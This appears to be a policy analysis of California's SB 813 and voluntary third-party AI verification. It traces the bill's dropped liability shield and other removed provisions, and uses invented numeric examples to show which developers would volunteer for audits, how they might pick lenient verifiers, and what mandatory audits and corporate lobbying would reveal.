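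The committee's staff objected that certified developers would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. Companies using the software would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about one might help to prove intent. Both are forms of moral hazard. The staff also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers lower their standards to compete for clients.

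McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with the presumption of reasonable care. The presumption was probably worth much less to developers, because a person who sues for negligence normally has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. The bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee and returned in January 2026 without the presumption. The Senate's analysis of that version does not explain the deletion, so the committee's objections to the original shield are the best available explanation.

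Trial lawyers and consumer groups had opposed the liability shield. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill even when it offered developers near-total immunity. The Chamber objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet preferred established international standards. After the shield was removed, TechNet complained that the bill lacked clear incentives.

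### What the signed law offers

By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By then it must also set rules for applying for designation and for suspending or ending it. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

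SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. A developer that volunteers for an audit under a standard identified through the law gains evidence for its defence if someone later sues. This evidence may add little, because courts can already consider whether a company followed industry standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed the final bill, feared that the clause would lead people to expect voluntary audits in practice. A developer might then volunteer mainly to avoid appearing careless to a court. The association also argued that the identified standards were undefined, that a state scheme was premature and that the bill did too little to ensure verifiers' competence.

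The legislature dropped several other provisions that would have affected what a developer could gain or what the public could learn:

- **An advanced standard.** A version from the summer of 2026 had two tiers, so a developer could show that it substantially exceeded the legal minimum. The higher tier might have worked as a signal, provided that a careless developer found it much harder to reach. Lawmakers removed both tiers on 24 August, less than three weeks after fiscal analysts had estimated that the scheme would probably cost tens of millions of dollars.
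- **Results.** The 2025 text made certifiers report which developers they had certified, the combined results of their assessments and whether developers had made the changes they ordered. Under the signed law, a verifier's annual report covers its methods, its funding and changes to its governance or application, but not its findings.
- **Procurement.** In January 2026 the bill would have had a state commission recommend requirements for the AI systems that California buys. The signed law contains no such duty.
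- **Financial independence.** The text of 24 August excluded verifiers that depended financially on the developer they were assessing. Two days later, an amendment allowed them to accept payment from that developer at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

Anthropic supported the final bill, arguing that ordinary audits check a company's internal controls, while verification organisations can also test what a model can do. This distinction matters because certifying management systems under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had no detectable effect on emissions. Yet SB 813 does not require verifiers to test any model. CalMatters does not list OpenAI among the bill's supporters, although OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law that requires annual audits.

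### Who would volunteer

A liability shield is worth most to a developer that expects many claims. In a hypothetical example, a safe developer expects to lose $10 million a year to lawsuits over its models, and a risky one expects to lose $100 million. Certification costs $5 million a year, and both developers can pass.

| Protection | Share of losses avoided | Safe developer's gain | Risky developer's gain | Who volunteers |
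|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 100% | 5 | 95 | Both |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 20% | −3 | 15 | Only the risky one |
| Audit as evidence | 2% | −4.8 | −3 | Neither |

The May 2025 compromise has the worst selection effect in this example because its protection is enough to attract the risky developer but too weak to attract the safe one. The complete defence attracts both but leaves more victims without compensation.

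A demanding test could keep the risky developer out. Suppose that developer needed another 100 of safeguards to pass. Even with a complete defence, it would then pay 105 to avoid losing 100, so only the safe developer would volunteer. With the weaker presumption, neither developer would join under the same test, because the safe developer already had no reason to. To attract only the safe developer, the legislature would have needed both a strict test and a generous reward.

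If the safeguards cost only 60, the risky developer would buy them, pass the test and become safer. But if the safeguards would have cut its losses from lawsuits to 10 even without the shield, ordinary liability already gave it a reason to buy them. The shield would improve safety only where liability had failed to, for example because the developer underestimated its own risk. Liability also fails with judgment-proof developers, but a shield offers them little, since they could not pay most claims anyway.

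The signed law has to rely on other rewards. Fathom argues that verification will give careful developers an advantage over their competitors, and Ball thinks a good reputation may be worth more to developers than avoiding a fine, because they want to sell to large companies in regulated industries. Suppose verification brings either developer 8 in extra sales. The safe one then gains 3.2 overall and the risky one gains 5, so both volunteer and customers learn nothing about which is safer. For verification to increase only the safe developer's sales, the test would have to be hard for the risky one to pass, and customers would have to know that.

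Insurers might judge a verifier's rigour better than most customers. An insurer that gave verified developers a discount would lose money if the verifier was lax, so it would have a reason to examine the verifier's methods. A state agency buying software could also require verification by a particular organisation, but SB 813 provides for neither this requirement nor the insurance discount.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

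Suppose two verifiers charge the same fee. Both pass 95 per cent of safe developers, but the strict one passes 20 per cent of risky developers and the lenient one passes 80 per cent. A certificate gives a complete defence, which is worth 10 to a safe developer and 100 to a risky one, and each developer can apply once a year.

| Expected protection, before fees | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier | Lenient verifier with a 10% chance of losing its licence |
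|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Risky developer | 20 | 80 | 72 |

Without a safeguard, the risky developer chooses the lenient verifier and the safe developer has no preference. Under Ball's scheme, all of a verifier's clients lose their protection if the verifier loses its licence. He expects this to prevent the problem because developers would avoid a verifier whose other clients might cause a disaster.

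In the example, only the safe developer responds to this threat. It can get equally good protection from the strict verifier, so it would leave the lenient one over even a 10 per cent chance of revocation. The risky developer has no good alternative, so it would stay with the lenient verifier unless the chance of revocation rose above 75 per cent.

The safeguard could still be useful because it leads the two developers to choose different verifiers. If client lists were public, the commission would know to inspect the lenient verifier's clients first. But if the lenient verifier charged just 1 less than the strict one, the safe developer would go back to it, and both developers would again have the same verifier.

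The threat also depends on when revocation takes effect. The example assumes that revocation removes protection for the whole year, including for the harm that prompted it. Under SB 813's 2025 text, protection depended on whether the system had a certificate when the injury occurred. A developer that caused a disaster could therefore have kept its protection against the resulting claims even if its certifier lost its licence afterwards.

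A commission might also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence. If one verifier covered three of six frontier developers, revocation would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. The SEC had a similar problem with expelling investment banks from its optional regime.

His exception for gross negligence would make the shield less valuable to the worst developers, although a victim would have to prove the negligence in court. His limits on how many of a verifier's staff come from the industry would reduce conflicts of interest, but would also leave verifiers with fewer people who understand frontier models.

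Even equally strict verifiers would not solve the problem if developers could hide failed assessments. A risky developer with a 20 per cent chance of passing each of three independent assessments has about a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one. It could then advertise the pass and hide any failures, because SB 813 does not require verifiers to report them. The bill bans fees that depend on the result, but verifiers may still be lenient because they want to be hired again.

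### Taking the choice away

Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo an audit, so a risky developer cannot decline one. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would go further. According to the California legislature's analysis in CalMatters, a large frontier developer would have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year to check whether it was obeying the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. A federal centre would receive the results and could suspend the verifier or refer a developer to the attorney general.

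A mandate of this kind would give the government comparable findings on every large developer, but would remove anything it could have learned from who volunteered. In the invented example above, with an easy test, it would have learned nothing under the complete defence or the signed law, because both developers made the same choice. But under the presumption of reasonable care, volunteering would have identified the risky developer.

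Developers would still choose their verifier, so a risky developer could look for a lenient one. The government could instead assign verifiers by lottery. In the example, a lottery between the two verifiers would reduce the risky developer's chance of passing from 80 to 50 per cent. A common fund could pay the verifiers, so that none depended on pleasing a particular developer. Anthropic suggested this kind of pooled funding in a policy framework it published in June 2026.

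The main objection to a mandate is that there may not be enough good verifiers. In a joint letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked common standards for audits or auditors. If the law forced every developer to hire an auditor at once, many audits might be poor, and a poor audit could give the public false confidence.

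Business groups have an interest in delaying audits, but the shortage of auditors is real. California's lawmakers have repeatedly removed audit requirements from AI bills, including an earlier version of SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks. SB 813 could make a later mandate more workable by setting criteria for verifiers before anyone has to hire one.

### Lobbying as a choice

A developer also makes a choice when it lobbies for one set of rules over another. Supporting a liability shield is little evidence that a developer is safe, since a risky developer has more to gain from one. Support for compulsory inspection seems more reassuring, because a risky developer has more to lose from it.

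But a letter of support has a low expected cost, even for a risky developer. Suppose a mandatory audit law would cost a safe developer $20 million and a risky one $500 million, and a public letter from either would raise the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. The letter's expected cost is then $200,000 for the safe developer and $5 million for the risky one. If the good publicity is worth $10 million to each, both will write the letter.

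Anthropic has lobbied for more than voluntary checks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the most powerful models should undergo compulsory outside testing and that the government should be able to block the release of unsafe ones. In 2024 the company was more tentative. It expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually but wanted to try out possible systems first.

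Anthropic may hold this position because its models pose little risk, or because it could comply easily. It already works with outside evaluators such as METR, so a mandate would probably require fewer changes from it than from a rival that has never worked with any. Its support is therefore better evidence that it would find verification easy than that its models are safe. Conviction may also have played a part, since Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, developed the idea of regulatory markets with Hadfield.

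Other supporters had their own interests. Fathom told the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers under the 2025 bill. Opposition is also hard to interpret. The Business Software Alliance is a trade association that speaks for many companies, so its objections do not show how risky any single member is.

A developer's conduct is harder to fake than what it says in letters. Under Anthropic's June framework, evaluators would receive an unredacted copy of a developer's risk report and be generally free to publish their concerns. Anthropic later gave METR the internal version of its August report but kept a veto over one of the resulting reviews.
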